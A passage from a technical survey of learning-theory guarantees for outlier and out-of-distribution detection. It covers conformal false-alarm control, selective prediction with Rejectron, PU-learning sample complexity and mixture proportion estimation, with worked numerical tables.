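| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% | 52% |

The measured FDR was at most 10% in every case. On the handwritten digits, a convolutional network detected 93% of outliers with AdaDetect and 3% when trained on ID data alone. The guarantee can therefore hold even when a detector finds almost none of the outliers.

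With 1,000 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, the procedure also has to flag either no inputs or at least ten, because the smallest possible p-value is too large to allow fewer alarms. A developer would need about 10,000 calibration inputs before the procedure could flag just one outlier in such a batch.

### Outliers in the calibration sample

In practice a supposedly clean calibration sample may contain some outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that this usually makes the detector too cautious. Suppose the sample contains n₀ ID inputs and n₁ outliers, and that on average a fraction D of these outliers fall on the alarm side of the threshold. Then

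false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (D − α)

The false-alarm rate stays below α as long as the detector flags the contaminating outliers at a rate above α. For example, a calibration set might contain 970 ID inputs and 30 outliers, with α = 0.02. The threshold then leaves about 20 of the 1,000 inputs on the alarm side. If 18 of these are outliers, the detector flags 60% of the outliers (D = 0.6), and the bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.2%, a tenth of what the developer allowed. The stricter threshold also misses more outliers.

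*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives an argument for the same effect. If outliers tend to look more suspicious than ID inputs, one can pair each draw in the contaminated sample with a draw from a clean sample that looks no more suspicious, so contamination can only raise the p-values of new ID inputs. The argument fails if the contaminating outliers look especially normal. According to the paper, it also fails if outliers enter the data used to train the score. In Bashari and colleagues' experiments, the training data were contaminated too, yet the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

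An obvious remedy is to delete the most suspicious calibration inputs, but this also deletes unusual ID inputs and so produces too many false alarms. Bashari and colleagues' method, Label-Trim, asks an expert to check the most suspicious ones and deletes only confirmed outliers. If the expert checks at most α(n + 1) inputs, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by no more than about 1/n₀, provided that any outliers left in the sample still look more suspicious than ID inputs. The next table shows averages over six image collections with CIFAR-10 as ID data, 5% contamination and α = 0.01:

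| Calibration sample | False-alarm rate | Detection rate relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Most suspicious 5% deleted unchecked | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 most suspicious checked (Label-Trim) | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed (ideal) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Only the ID inputs among 50 checked at random | 0% | 0 |

The last method never raises an alarm, because 50 calibration inputs cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.01. A large sample with some contamination is therefore more useful here than a small clean one.

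### The objection that silence satisfies the guarantee

A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero and an FDR of zero, so it satisfies both guarantees while missing every outlier. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often results in low detection rates, and therefore uses conformal methods only as a heuristic for generating artificial outliers during training.

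One reply is that a conformal detector that tests inputs one at a time does raise alarms. For continuous scores, its average false-alarm rate is at least α − 1/(n + 1), which is close to the permitted maximum of α. A stricter threshold on the same score would only miss more outliers. A low detection rate is therefore due to the score function, which the developer can try to improve. This reply only partly succeeds, because a random score also has a false-alarm rate close to α and still misses 95% of outliers at α = 0.05. The reply also does not apply to FDR control, where a procedure may raise no alarms at all.

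False alarms also cause problems of their own. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank that must review each suspicious transaction and perhaps contact the customer. Limiting the fraction of wasted reviews helps the bank even if it does not know how much fraud it misses.

The impossibility theorems show that in-distribution data cannot support a guarantee about missed outliers without further assumptions. A developer who has only this data and makes no such assumptions can therefore guarantee only a limit on false alarms. That limit does not show how useful the detector is, so the developer still needs separate evidence on missed outliers, for instance from tests on known ones.

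### Selective prediction with an unlabelled test batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, offer a guarantee that silence does not satisfy. They consider a classifier that may decline to classify some inputs. The learner receives n ID inputs with class labels and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution, which may be completely different. With high probability, it has to keep two quantities small:

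- the probability that it accepts a new test input and misclassifies it;
- the probability that it rejects a new ID input.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the term PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, for learning that must make few errors on the test inputs it accepts and reject few inputs from P. A learner that accepts everything may fail the first requirement, and one that rejects everything fails the second. PQ learning does not require the learner to reject an outlier that the classifier classifies correctly. It also does not limit how many test inputs the learner rejects, since the learner may have to reject nearly all of them if they look nothing like the ID data.

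Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a set H of two-way classifiers:

1. Choose a classifier h in H that makes no errors on the ID sample.
2. Look for another classifier c in H that agrees with h on the whole ID sample but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, reject all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

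The proof assumes realisability, meaning that H contains the true labelling rule f and that f is the same for ID and test inputs. Since f agrees with h on the ID sample, the algorithm could always choose f in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs on which h and f disagree therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the batch, and these are the accepted inputs that h mislabels.

The bound on rejections uses the fact that Rejectron never rejects an input in the ID sample. Every round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the accepted region depends on about 1/ε classifiers from H. The algorithm therefore rejects new ID inputs at a rate of order d/(εn), ignoring logarithms, by an argument like the one for ordinary realisable learning. The two error rates balance when ε is about √(d/n).

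The theorem sets ε equal to

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on test inputs is then at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on ID inputs is at most ε*. Limiting these rates to 10% and 5% for a linear classifier on ten measurements (d = 11), with δ = 0.05, takes about 487,000 labelled ID inputs and as many unlabelled test inputs.

The sample size grows like d/ε², whereas ordinary realisable learning needs only d/ε. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on d/ε² in general, even with unlimited test inputs. If an adversary chooses the test inputs, the training and test samples must both be of order d/ε².

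Realisability is a strong assumption. If the best classifier in H has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can in general bring both the error rate and the rejection rate below √(η/8). With an η of 1%, for example, one of them may be at least 3.5%. The assumption that f stays the same also rules out cases where the correct label for an input changes between training and use.

### What selective prediction implies for outlier detection

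Goldwasser and colleagues mention that their setting includes anomaly detection when all training inputs have the same label. Let f be 0 for ID inputs and 1 for outliers, and let h be 0 everywhere. The errors on accepted inputs are then exactly the missed outliers. If outliers make up a share π of the test distribution, the theorem gives πM ≤ 2ε*, so the miss rate M is at most 2ε*/π.

This guarantee does bound the miss rate, but it requires an unlabelled mixture from deployment and a classifier in H that separates ID inputs from outliers perfectly. It also has the familiar factor of 1/π. Limiting the miss rate to 10% at π = 10%, with d = 11, takes about 66 million inputs in each sample.

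The test batch makes this possible. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, all outliers sit at a single point in a gap too narrow to notice in the ID sample. That point appears repeatedly in a test batch, so a classifier that flags only this point disagrees with h on about a fraction π of the batch. Rejectron rejects the point if this fraction exceeds ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters, with eight lower-case letters as ID data. This version scores inputs as Blanchard and colleagues do and rejects those that clearly belong to the test batch. Half of the test inputs were capitals in one experiment and nearly identical copies of letters that the original classifier had misclassified in another. With a suitable threshold, the method rejected few ID letters and made few errors in both experiments. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without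 seeing the test batch, performed well on the capitals but accepted many of the copies, which look normal individually and can be detected only by their number.

Step 2 of Rejectron is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms for basic sets of classifiers like these that remain efficient in theory as the number of measurements grows. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds another, which first trains a classifier and then uses both unlabelled samples to decide where to trust it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the idea to systems that learn to act by imitating an expert and hand control back in unfamiliar conditions.

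### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the computation easier by deciding only whether to accept the whole batch. The learner receives the same kinds of data as in PQ learning. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier, and it has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

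- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the ID inputs, it accepts.

Soundness holds for every test distribution, even though the learner uses no test labels. Klivans and colleagues' main method compares averages of the two distributions, such as the means of individual measurements and of products of several measurements. If any differ too much, the learner rejects the batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled ID data and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and its mean depends only on these averages. If the averages match, a polynomial that is close to the true rule on ID data is therefore also close to it on test data, provided polynomials can approximate the rule well enough from above and below.

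This efficiency depends on assumptions about the ID data. For linear classifiers on p measurements, in the realisable case, the running time is p raised to a power of order log(1/ε), but this result assumes that the ID inputs have a standard normal distribution. For some richer sets of classifiers, such as those that accept a convex region, every such learner needs time exponential in p, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √p. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

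Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can be turned into a learner of this kind, and *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) establishes an equivalence between the two models. The two models are still quite different for a user. Completeness protects a batch from rejection only if it has exactly the ID distribution, so the learner may reject an entire river sample because 1% of its insects are foreign. The learner may also accept the sample and misidentify those insects, as long as its total error rate is at most ε.

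## How the sample sizes compare with in-distribution classification

An ordinary ID classifier needs on the order of d/ε labelled inputs in the realisable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case. A developer with an ID sample and an unlabelled mixture can train a detector to the same overall accuracy with samples of the same order. Bounding the miss rate takes more data, by a factor of 1/π in the realisable case and up to 1/π² in the agnostic case. Part of this extra data is needed because outliers are rare, and would be needed even if every input had a membership label.

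### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Learning theorists call this problem PU learning, or learning from positive and unlabelled examples. The positive examples are the ID sample and the unlabelled ones are the mixture. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, collect and extend the bounds on both sample sizes. They bound the overall error, (1 − π)f + πM, where f is the false-alarm rate and M is the miss rate. Their α is the ID share, 1 − π.

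As Du and colleagues point out, PU learning covers detection but not the classification of accepted inputs. A developer who needs both can train a classifier on the class labels of the same ID sample, which requires the usual sample size for classification. The combined system's error is at most the sum of the detector's and classifier's errors.

In the realisable case, some detector h* in the set H accepts every ID input and flags every outlier. Bing Liu and three co-authors introduced a simple algorithm for this case in 2002, in work on sorting text documents. The algorithm considers the detectors in H that accept the whole ID sample and chooses one that accepts the fewest inputs from the mixture. It does not require the value of π.

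Suppose each detector in H flags one interval of a single measurement and accepts everything else. A scientist has 1,000 ID inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a narrow gap. She also has a mixture of 1,000 inputs that includes 100 outliers, all in the gap. The flagged interval cannot contain any input from the ID sample, so between 0 and 1 it must fit between two neighbouring ID inputs. Such intervals contain about one mixture input on average, and the fullest usually contain around ten. The one around the gap, however, contains at least 100. The algorithm flags that interval, misses no outliers and raises false alarms on about 0.2% of ID inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no algorithm can learn a very similar set of domains from ID data alone.

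The general proof compares the chosen detector h with h*:

1. If n is of order d/ε, ignoring logarithms, the ID sample very probably contains a point from every region that has an ID probability of at least ε and on which two detectors in H disagree. Since h accepts the whole sample, it flags less than a fraction ε of ID inputs.
2. By the choice of h, it accepts no more of the mixture sample than h* does. The outliers in the sample that h misses therefore cannot outnumber the ID inputs that it wrongly flags.
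3. These false alarms make up less than a fraction ε of the mixture, so the sample contains only about εm of them, and at most about εm missed outliers.
4. If m is also of order d/ε, a region that contains so few sampled inputs has a true probability of order ε. The missed outliers' share of the mixture, πM, is therefore of order ε too.

Mansouri and Ben-David's version of the proof shows that samples of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε are enough to bound the overall error by 14ε. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) also builds on this result. Apart from the factor ln(1/ε), this sample size matches the rate for ordinary realisable classification, but the developer needs two samples of that size instead of one.

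### Neither sample can replace the other

Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the ID sample must be of order d/ε even if the mixture sample is unlimited. As in the lower bound for ordinary classification, their construction has one common species and d − 1 rare ones. The common species is known, and each rare one may be known or foreign. The mixture looks the same whichever rare species are foreign, so only the ID sample can show that a rare species is known, and a sample much smaller than d/ε includes too few of the rare species. The constant in their proof is about 1/32,000, so the result shows how the required sample size scales but doesn't give a realistic value for n.

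Their lower bound on the mixture sample size depends on a new quantity, the claw number 𝔥. This is the largest number for which there are arbitrarily large sets of points where H can flag any 𝔥 points and accept the rest. If the outliers are 𝔥 such points among a huge number of possible ID inputs, a learner cannot identify them from the ID sample. It can identify them from the mixture because they recur there, but this takes on the order of 𝔥/ε inputs.

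The claw number 𝔥 is never larger than d and can be much smaller. For linear detectors on ten measurements, 𝔥 is 5 and d is 11. For detectors that flag one interval, 𝔥 is 1, so they need a mixture. For detectors that accept one interval, 𝔥 is 0, and the developer can accept everything between the smallest and largest ID values. The mixture size that learning requires lies between 𝔥/ε and d/ε, but where in that range is still an open question.

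### When the ID sample is biased

These results assume that the clean sample has the same distribution as the ID inputs in the mixture, but it may underrepresent some known species. Let r be the smallest ratio, over all regions, of a region's probability under the clean sample's distribution to its true ID probability. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the same algorithm then needs on the order of d/(rε) ID inputs, up to logarithms, and that the mixture doesn't have to be larger than before. No algorithm can do much better. For example, if one known species is a fifth as common in the scientist's collection as among the known insects in the river, the ID sample has to be about five times as large.

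Learning requires far more data if the clean sample also contains inputs that never occur in the river, such as museum specimens from another continent. The perfect detector for the river may flag these specimens, so a rule that requires accepting the whole clean sample can rule out that detector. Mansouri and Ben-David divide the input space into small boxes, discard each clean input whose box contains no mixture input, and apply the original rule to the rest. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of measurements, as in the covering argument for ID data alone.

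This growth is unavoidable in general. With 50 measurements between 0 and 1, and known and foreign inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, the paper's lower bound is about 23 million inputs in total for ε = δ = 0.05. The bound applies to a set H with a VC dimension of only 1, even when the clean sample covers every ID region at half its true probability or more.

### The agnostic case with a known share

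If no detector in H is perfect, the developer can no longer insist on accepting the whole ID sample. With a known π, the learner can instead minimise

(fraction of the mixture accepted) + 2(1 − π) · (fraction of the ID sample flagged)

By the mixture identity, the first fraction is (1 − π)(1 − f) + πM on average. Adding 2(1 − π)f gives (1 − π) + (1 − π)f + πM, which is the overall error plus the constant 1 − π. The best detector for this objective therefore has the lowest overall error.

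Uniform convergence applies to each of the two fractions, so samples of order d/ε² are enough to come within ε of the lowest overall error in H. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama established this upper bound in 2015. Mansouri and Ben-David add a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors, for both samples and every H with a VC dimension of at least 4. Their proof fixes π at 50% and gives the learner this value, so it confirms the dependence on d and ε but does not show how the required sample size changes when outliers are rare.

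### From overall error to miss rate

These results are consistent with the theorems of Blanchard and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, whose sample sizes contain 1/π², because those theorems bound the miss rate M rather than the overall error. The overall error includes πM, so an overall error of at most e guarantees only that M is at most e/π.

To ensure a miss rate of at most ε from a bound on the overall error, the developer needs an overall error of at most πε. Replacing ε by πε turns d/ε into d/(πε) and d/ε² into d/(π²ε²). For a linear detector on ten measurements (d = 11) and ε = 0.05, the leading terms, without constants or logarithms, are:

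| Case | Overall error within 5% | Miss rate within 5%, π = 10% | Miss rate within 5%, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realisable | 220 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| Agnostic, known π | 4,400 | 440,000 | 44 million |

The agnostic figures have the same order as Blanchard and colleagues' bound, so the results agree.

In the agnostic case, however, the conversion needs an extra condition on false alarms. Suppose π is 1% and the best detector in H catches every outlier but flags 1% of ID inputs. Its overall error is 0.99%. A detector that accepts everything misses every outlier but raises no false alarms, so its overall error is 1%. The difference of 0.01 percentage points is within πε for ε = 1%. An excess overall error of πε therefore limits the excess miss rate to ε only if the trained detector raises at least as many false alarms as the best one. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing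 detectors under a common false-alarm cap and bounding the two error rates separately. The realisable case does not have this problem, because the best detector raises no false alarms.

The realisable case also avoids the 1/π² factor, because its proof compares two small counts, missed outliers and false alarms. The threshold algorithm subtracts two large fractions, and its proof allows for the worst-case sampling noise. For a fixed detector that flags a fraction F of the mixture, the variance of the observed fraction is F(1 − F)/m, so measuring M to within ε takes on the order of F/(π²ε²) mixture inputs when F is small. If false alarms are much rarer than outliers, F is at most about π, and the number of inputs needed falls to the order of 1/(πε²). At π = 1% and a miss rate of 20%, a better score function that reduces the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% also cuts the number of mixture inputs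 needed by a factor of about six.

### What membership labels would save

*Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* provides the benchmark for a developer who has m identified outliers. It gives the smallest excess miss rate that any learner can guarantee under a false-alarm cap, whatever the distributions are. If the learner knows the ID distribution, there are three possibilities, ignoring logarithms:

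- √(d/m), if H contains two detectors that each flag something the other accepts and that both accept some third input;
- d/m, if H contains no such pair and no single detector under the cap flags everything that the others flag;
- zero, if H contains no such pair and there is such a detector.

In the first case, the learner may have to compare the number of outliers in two regions, and the noise in that comparison is of order 1/√m. In the second case, the relevant detectors are nested, so that one flags everything the other does and more. A single outlier in the extra region shows that the larger one is better. In the third case, the learner picks the most inclusive detector and needs no outliers.

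Ordinary agnostic classification has no such easy cases, because its distribution-free rate is never faster than 1/√n if the set contains at least two classifiers. Detection with identified outliers can therefore need less data than ID classification, but only for very simple sets such as thresholds on a fixed score. If the learner knows the ID distribution only from a sample, on the order of d/ε² ID inputs are enough to keep the false-alarm rate within ε of the cap, and similar rates hold for the miss rate.

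For most sets H, an excess miss rate of ε thus takes on the order of d/ε² identified outliers. To find them, a scientist would have to sort about d/(πε²) specimens from the river, whereas an unlabelled mixture has to contain about d/(π²ε²). With d = 11, ε = 0.05 and π = 10%, these leading terms are 4,400 outliers, 44,000 sorted specimens and 440,000 unsorted ones. In the agnostic bounds, the lack of labels therefore multiplies the number of specimens needed by 1/π. In the realisable case, about d/ε outliers are enough, and finding them means sorting about d/(πε) specimens, the same order as the unlabelled mixture. Labels then don't reduce the number of river specimens needed, although they do reduce the number of ID inputs.

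For the overall error, the comparison can even favour the mixture. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, bound the excess overall error for both kinds of data with the same proof technique. For a known π, the bounds are the same constant times

- (1 − π)/√n + π/√m_out with m_out identified outliers;
- 2(1 − π)/√n + 1/√m with a mixture of m inputs.

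The ID term doubles because the learner uses the ID sample twice, once to estimate false alarms and once to subtract the ID part of the mixture. With 10,000 ID inputs and π = 10%, a mixture of 10,000 inputs contains about 1,000 outliers, but it gives a smaller bound than labelled data only if there are fewer than 28 identified outliers. With an unlimited mixture, the mixture bound is smaller for up to 123 identified outliers. If the labelled data are a fully labelled random sample from deployment, the mixture bound is never smaller than the labelled-data bound, provided outliers are a minority and the two ID samples are the same size. These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they suggest but don't prove which data will work better.

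A developer can also combine all three kinds of data. In *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2017) do this with weighted averages of the different risk estimates. Their error bounds shrink with the inverse square root of each sample size, but a suitable weighting can reduce the variance of the estimated risk. With 10,000 ID inputs, 1,000 identified outliers, π = 10% and losses that vary equally in both groups, their formula implies that an unlimited mixture cuts this variance by about 60%.

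### The guarantees side by side

The next table compares the main guarantees. The sample sizes leave out constants, logarithms and δ. "Excess" means the excess over the best function in H, and D is the number of network parameters.

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | Sample counted | Order of sample size | Error left with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID classification | Excess ID risk | Labelled ID inputs | d/ε realisable, d/ε² agnostic | None |
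| Neyman-Pearson with identified outliers | Excess miss rate under a false-alarm cap | Identified outliers | d/ε² for most sets H | None |
| Mansouri and Ben-David, realisable | Overall error | ID sample and mixture, each | d/ε | None |
| The same, converted | Miss rate | ID sample and mixture, each | d/(πε) | None |
| Mansouri and Ben-David, agnostic, known π | Excess overall error | ID sample and mixture, each | d/ε² | None |
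| Blanchard and colleagues | Excess miss rate under a false-alarm cap | ID sample and mixture, each | d/(π²ε²) | None |
| Liu and colleagues, threshold setting | Miss rate | ID sample and mixture, each | 1/(π²ε²) | None in the miss rate, but no limit on false alarms |
| Du and colleagues, SAL | Loss on ID inputs plus loss on outliers | Mixture | D/(π⁴ε²) | Bias from the filter's errors |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron | Miss rate | ID sample and test batch, each | d/(π²ε²) | None if realisable |
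| Garov and Chaudhuri, outliers at a known distance | False-alarm rate, with no misses | ID inputs | k/ε, with k exponential in the number of measurements | None |
| Fang and colleagues, artificial outliers | Excess overall error | ID inputs, with at least as many generated points | 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴ | Shift term, unless their two assumptions hold |
| Yao and colleagues, substitutes | Overall error | ID inputs and substitutes together | d/ε² | Shift term, up to π times the fraction of outliers in uncovered regions |
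| Bates and colleagues, conformal p-values | Average false-alarm rate, at most α | ID calibration inputs | 1/α to allow any alarms | No limit on misses |

Rejectron needs d/(π²ε²) inputs even in the realisable case, whereas the algorithm that accepts the fewest mixture inputs needs only d/(πε). Goldwasser and colleagues' analysis of Rejectron allows the known classes to change between training and use, but the other algorithm assumes that the mixture's ID part has the same distribution as the clean sample, or at least that the clean sample covers it.

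Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms takes far fewer samples than guaranteeing a limit on misses. Blanchard and colleagues' mixture-based control of the false discovery rate has an error term that is larger than 1/√n + 1/√m and depends on the VC dimension. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) contrasts this with control based on ranks in the ID sample, which has no error term.

### Where SAL's fourth power comes from

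Let A again be the lower bound on the outliers' contribution to the filter's scores. If A is at least π and D is large, the mixture's sampling error in SAL's final bound is proportional to √D / (π²√((1 − π)m)). Requiring this error to be at most ε and squaring gives

m ≥ D / (π⁴(1 − π)ε²)

again without constants. The theorem also sets a minimum size for the mixture, which grows like 1/π⁴ whatever ε is. Reducing π from 10% to 1% multiplies the requirement by about 9,100, compared with 110 for the threshold algorithm. If the gradients of outliers and ID inputs stay a fixed distance apart while π falls, A shrinks at least as fast as π² and eventually drops below π. It then replaces one of the two factors of π in the sampling error, and the requirement grows like 1/π⁶ or faster.

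The fourth power is probably an artefact of the way the theorem combines its terms. Du and colleagues' bounds on the filter give a sampling error of order √(D/m)/π in the fraction of outliers overlooked, and of order √(D/m) in the fraction of ID inputs kept. Since ID inputs outnumber outliers by a factor of about 1/π, the second error also becomes √(D/m)/π as a share of the candidates. Adding the two errors would give a required mixture size of order D/(π²ε²), with the same dependence on π as threshold setting. The published bound instead multiplies the two factors of 1/π. The filter itself may therefore need far less data than the theorem requires when outliers are rare.

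### Putting a real network into the bound

All these orders assume that d is small compared with the sample. A deep network's VC dimension is typically at least of the order of its number of parameters, so using the parameter count for d tends to understate the bound. The next table gives √(d/n) for n = 25,000, the number of CIFAR images that Du and colleagues used for training. The last column divides this by π = 10%, as in a bound on the miss rate from a mixture of the same size.

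| Detector | d | √(d/n) | √(d/n)/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fixed score | 1 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Linear, ten measurements | 11 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Linear, 128 fixed network features | 129 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Wide ResNet, all parameters | 2.2 million | 9.4 | 94 |
| Network with a billion parameters | 1 billion | 200 | 2,000 |

For both networks, the bound is as uninformative as SAL's, with or without outlier labels. Using all 50,000 CIFAR training images would only divide the figures by 1.4, and reducing √(d/n) to 0.05 for the Wide ResNet would take 880 million labelled images. Deep detectors and deep classifiers both often perform well on samples far too small for the theory to guarantee it, so equal orders of d/ε² do not show that they need similar amounts of data in practice.

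The bound does not depend on the network's size if the developer uses fresh samples only to set the threshold. With 25,000 fresh ID inputs, 25,000 mixture inputs and π = 10%, Liu and colleagues' theorem gives ε = 0.18 at 95% confidence. If the developer aims for a miss rate of 5%, the theorem guarantees that the true rate is at most 23%.

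## Whether the share of outliers must be known

A developer needs a value for the outlier share π to set an alarm threshold on an unlabelled mixture, or to come within ε of the best detector in the agnostic case. The ID sample and the mixture can give a lower bound on π. Without further assumptions, they cannot give an upper bound, which the guarantee on missed outliers requires.

### Two shares, one mixture

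Let U be the distribution of the known insects, and V that of foreign insects that look like none of them. Suppose 20% of the specimens in a river are foreign, and half of these belong to species that look exactly like the known ones. The outliers then have the distribution 0.5U + 0.5V, and the mixture is

0.8U + 0.2(0.5U + 0.5V) = 0.9U + 0.1V

In a second river, only 10% of the specimens are foreign, all of them from V, and the mixture is the same. Yet a detector that accepts 95% of U and flags all of V misses 47.5% of the foreign specimens in the first river and none in the second.

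Blanchard and colleagues point out that every share above the true one fits the data equally well, because one can always count some of the ID inputs as outliers. Even a share of π = 100% is possible, since the whole mixture could consist of outliers.

### Irreducibility

To make π identifiable, Blanchard and colleagues assume that the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture of the ID distribution and something else. Later papers call this condition irreducibility. V satisfies it, but 0.5U + 0.5V does not. Under irreducibility, π is the smallest share that can explain the difference between the two samples:

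π = 1 − inf p_mix(x)/p_in(x)

The infimum is over inputs with a positive ID density. The ratio p_mix/p_in equals (1 − π) + π · p_out/p_in, so it approaches 1 − π as outliers become rare relative to ID inputs. Irreducibility ensures that it gets arbitrarily close to this value. If p_out/p_in instead has an infimum r > 0, the formula gives π(1 − r). In the first river, r is 0.5, so the formula gives 10% when the true share is 20%.

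Estimating a share in this way is called mixture proportion estimation. Irreducibility holds if some ID inputs resemble no outlier, but it can also hold when the two groups overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the ID variance is at least as large as the outlier variance. Irreducibility fails if the outliers have the larger variance. For example, if ID inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, r is about 0.26 and a true outlier share of 10% appears to be 7.4%.

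One could define π as the smallest share of outliers that fits the data, since no detector can separate foreign specimens from known ones that look the same. This definition leaves out the lookalikes, which a scientist has to count as misses to know how many foreign insects go unnoticed.

### A lower limit but no upper limit

A lower limit on π needs no assumption about the outliers. If a detector accepts a fraction a of ID inputs and b of the mixture, then b is at least (1 − π)a, so π is at least 1 − b/a. For a = 0.95 and b = 0.875, the limit is 7.9%. If a and b are each estimated from a sample of 10,000, the limit falls to 5.1% at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A limit above zero also shows that the mixture contains outliers.

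Blanchard and colleagues prove that no comparable upper limit exists unless the ID distribution is confined to a finite set of inputs or similarly restricted. Suppose a tiny region where ID inputs can occur is removed from any mixture. The new mixture cannot contain any ID share, because that share would put some inputs in the region, so its π is 100%. If the region is small enough, samples from the old and new mixtures will almost always look the same. An upper limit that is valid for the new mixture must therefore be 100% for the old one too.

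The same construction shows why an estimate of π can converge arbitrarily slowly. If the old mixture contains no outliers, π is 0% before the change and 100% after it, so any estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases. Blanchard and colleagues give an estimator that converges to π for every irreducible outlier distribution, but no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for all such distributions.

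### Conditions that give a rate

*A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation* (Scott, 2015) proved the first convergence rate for this estimator under a stronger condition. There must be an anchor set, a region where ID inputs occur with positive probability and outliers never do. In the insect example, this could be a wing shape that no foreign species has. If 30% of the known insects and 27% of the mixture have that shape, then 1 − π is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, so π is 10%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) bounds the error by a term of order √(log n/n) + √(log m/m). The constant depends on the distributions, and the estimator searches so many regions that it is impractical to compute.

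Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, replace the region with a smooth function h from a chosen family. Their separability condition requires that

- the average of h over outliers is at most β above its minimum;
- the average of h over ID inputs is higher than that by at least a gap g.

An anchor set corresponds to a function that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, with β = 0. Their algorithm tries different values of π. For each one, it subtracts the corresponding ID share from the mixture and measures how far the remainder is from a valid distribution. If π is too small, the algorithm subtracts too much and leaves negative probabilities.

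When β is zero, the error is of order 1/√min(n, m), but the theorem for one version of the estimator requires more than (12/π)² ln(1/δ)/g² inputs in each sample and holds with probability 1 − 4δ. At π = 10% and 95% confidence, each sample must contain more than 63,000/g² inputs. The published algorithm stops searching at a share of 10%, so it never returns a lower share and is unsuitable for rare outliers.

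### Estimating the share from the best bin

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose a simpler method, Best Bin Estimation. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses it. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier to tell the ID sample from the mixture, with high scores for inputs that look ID.
2. Score fresh inputs from both sources.
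3. For each threshold, compute the fractions â and b̂ of the ID inputs and of the mixture that score at least that high. These inputs form the "bin".
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest value of b̂/â plus a margin for sampling error. The margin is slightly more than (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)))/â.
5. Estimate π as 1 − b̂/â at that threshold.

Without the margin, the algorithm would tend to pick a bin with very few inputs, whose ratio is low by chance. The next table shows four thresholds for π = 10%, samples of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, with the fractions at their expected values:

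| ID inputs in bin, a | Outliers in bin, M | Mixture in bin, b | b/a | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.952 |
| 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 0.906 | 0.037 | 0.943 |
| 30% | 0% | 27.0% | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.900 | 2.960 | 3.860 |

The algorithm chooses the second row and estimates π as 9.4%. The estimate is low because outliers in the bin reduce it by πM/a, or 0.6 points. If some threshold keeps a fixed fraction of ID inputs and no outliers, the error is of order 1/√min(n, m).

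With this estimate, the mixture identity gives the detector in the first row a miss rate of 15% instead of 20%. A developer needs to estimate π at a different threshold from the miss rate, because substituting 1 − b/a for π in the identity always gives a miss rate of zero, however bad the detector is.

### When irreducibility fails

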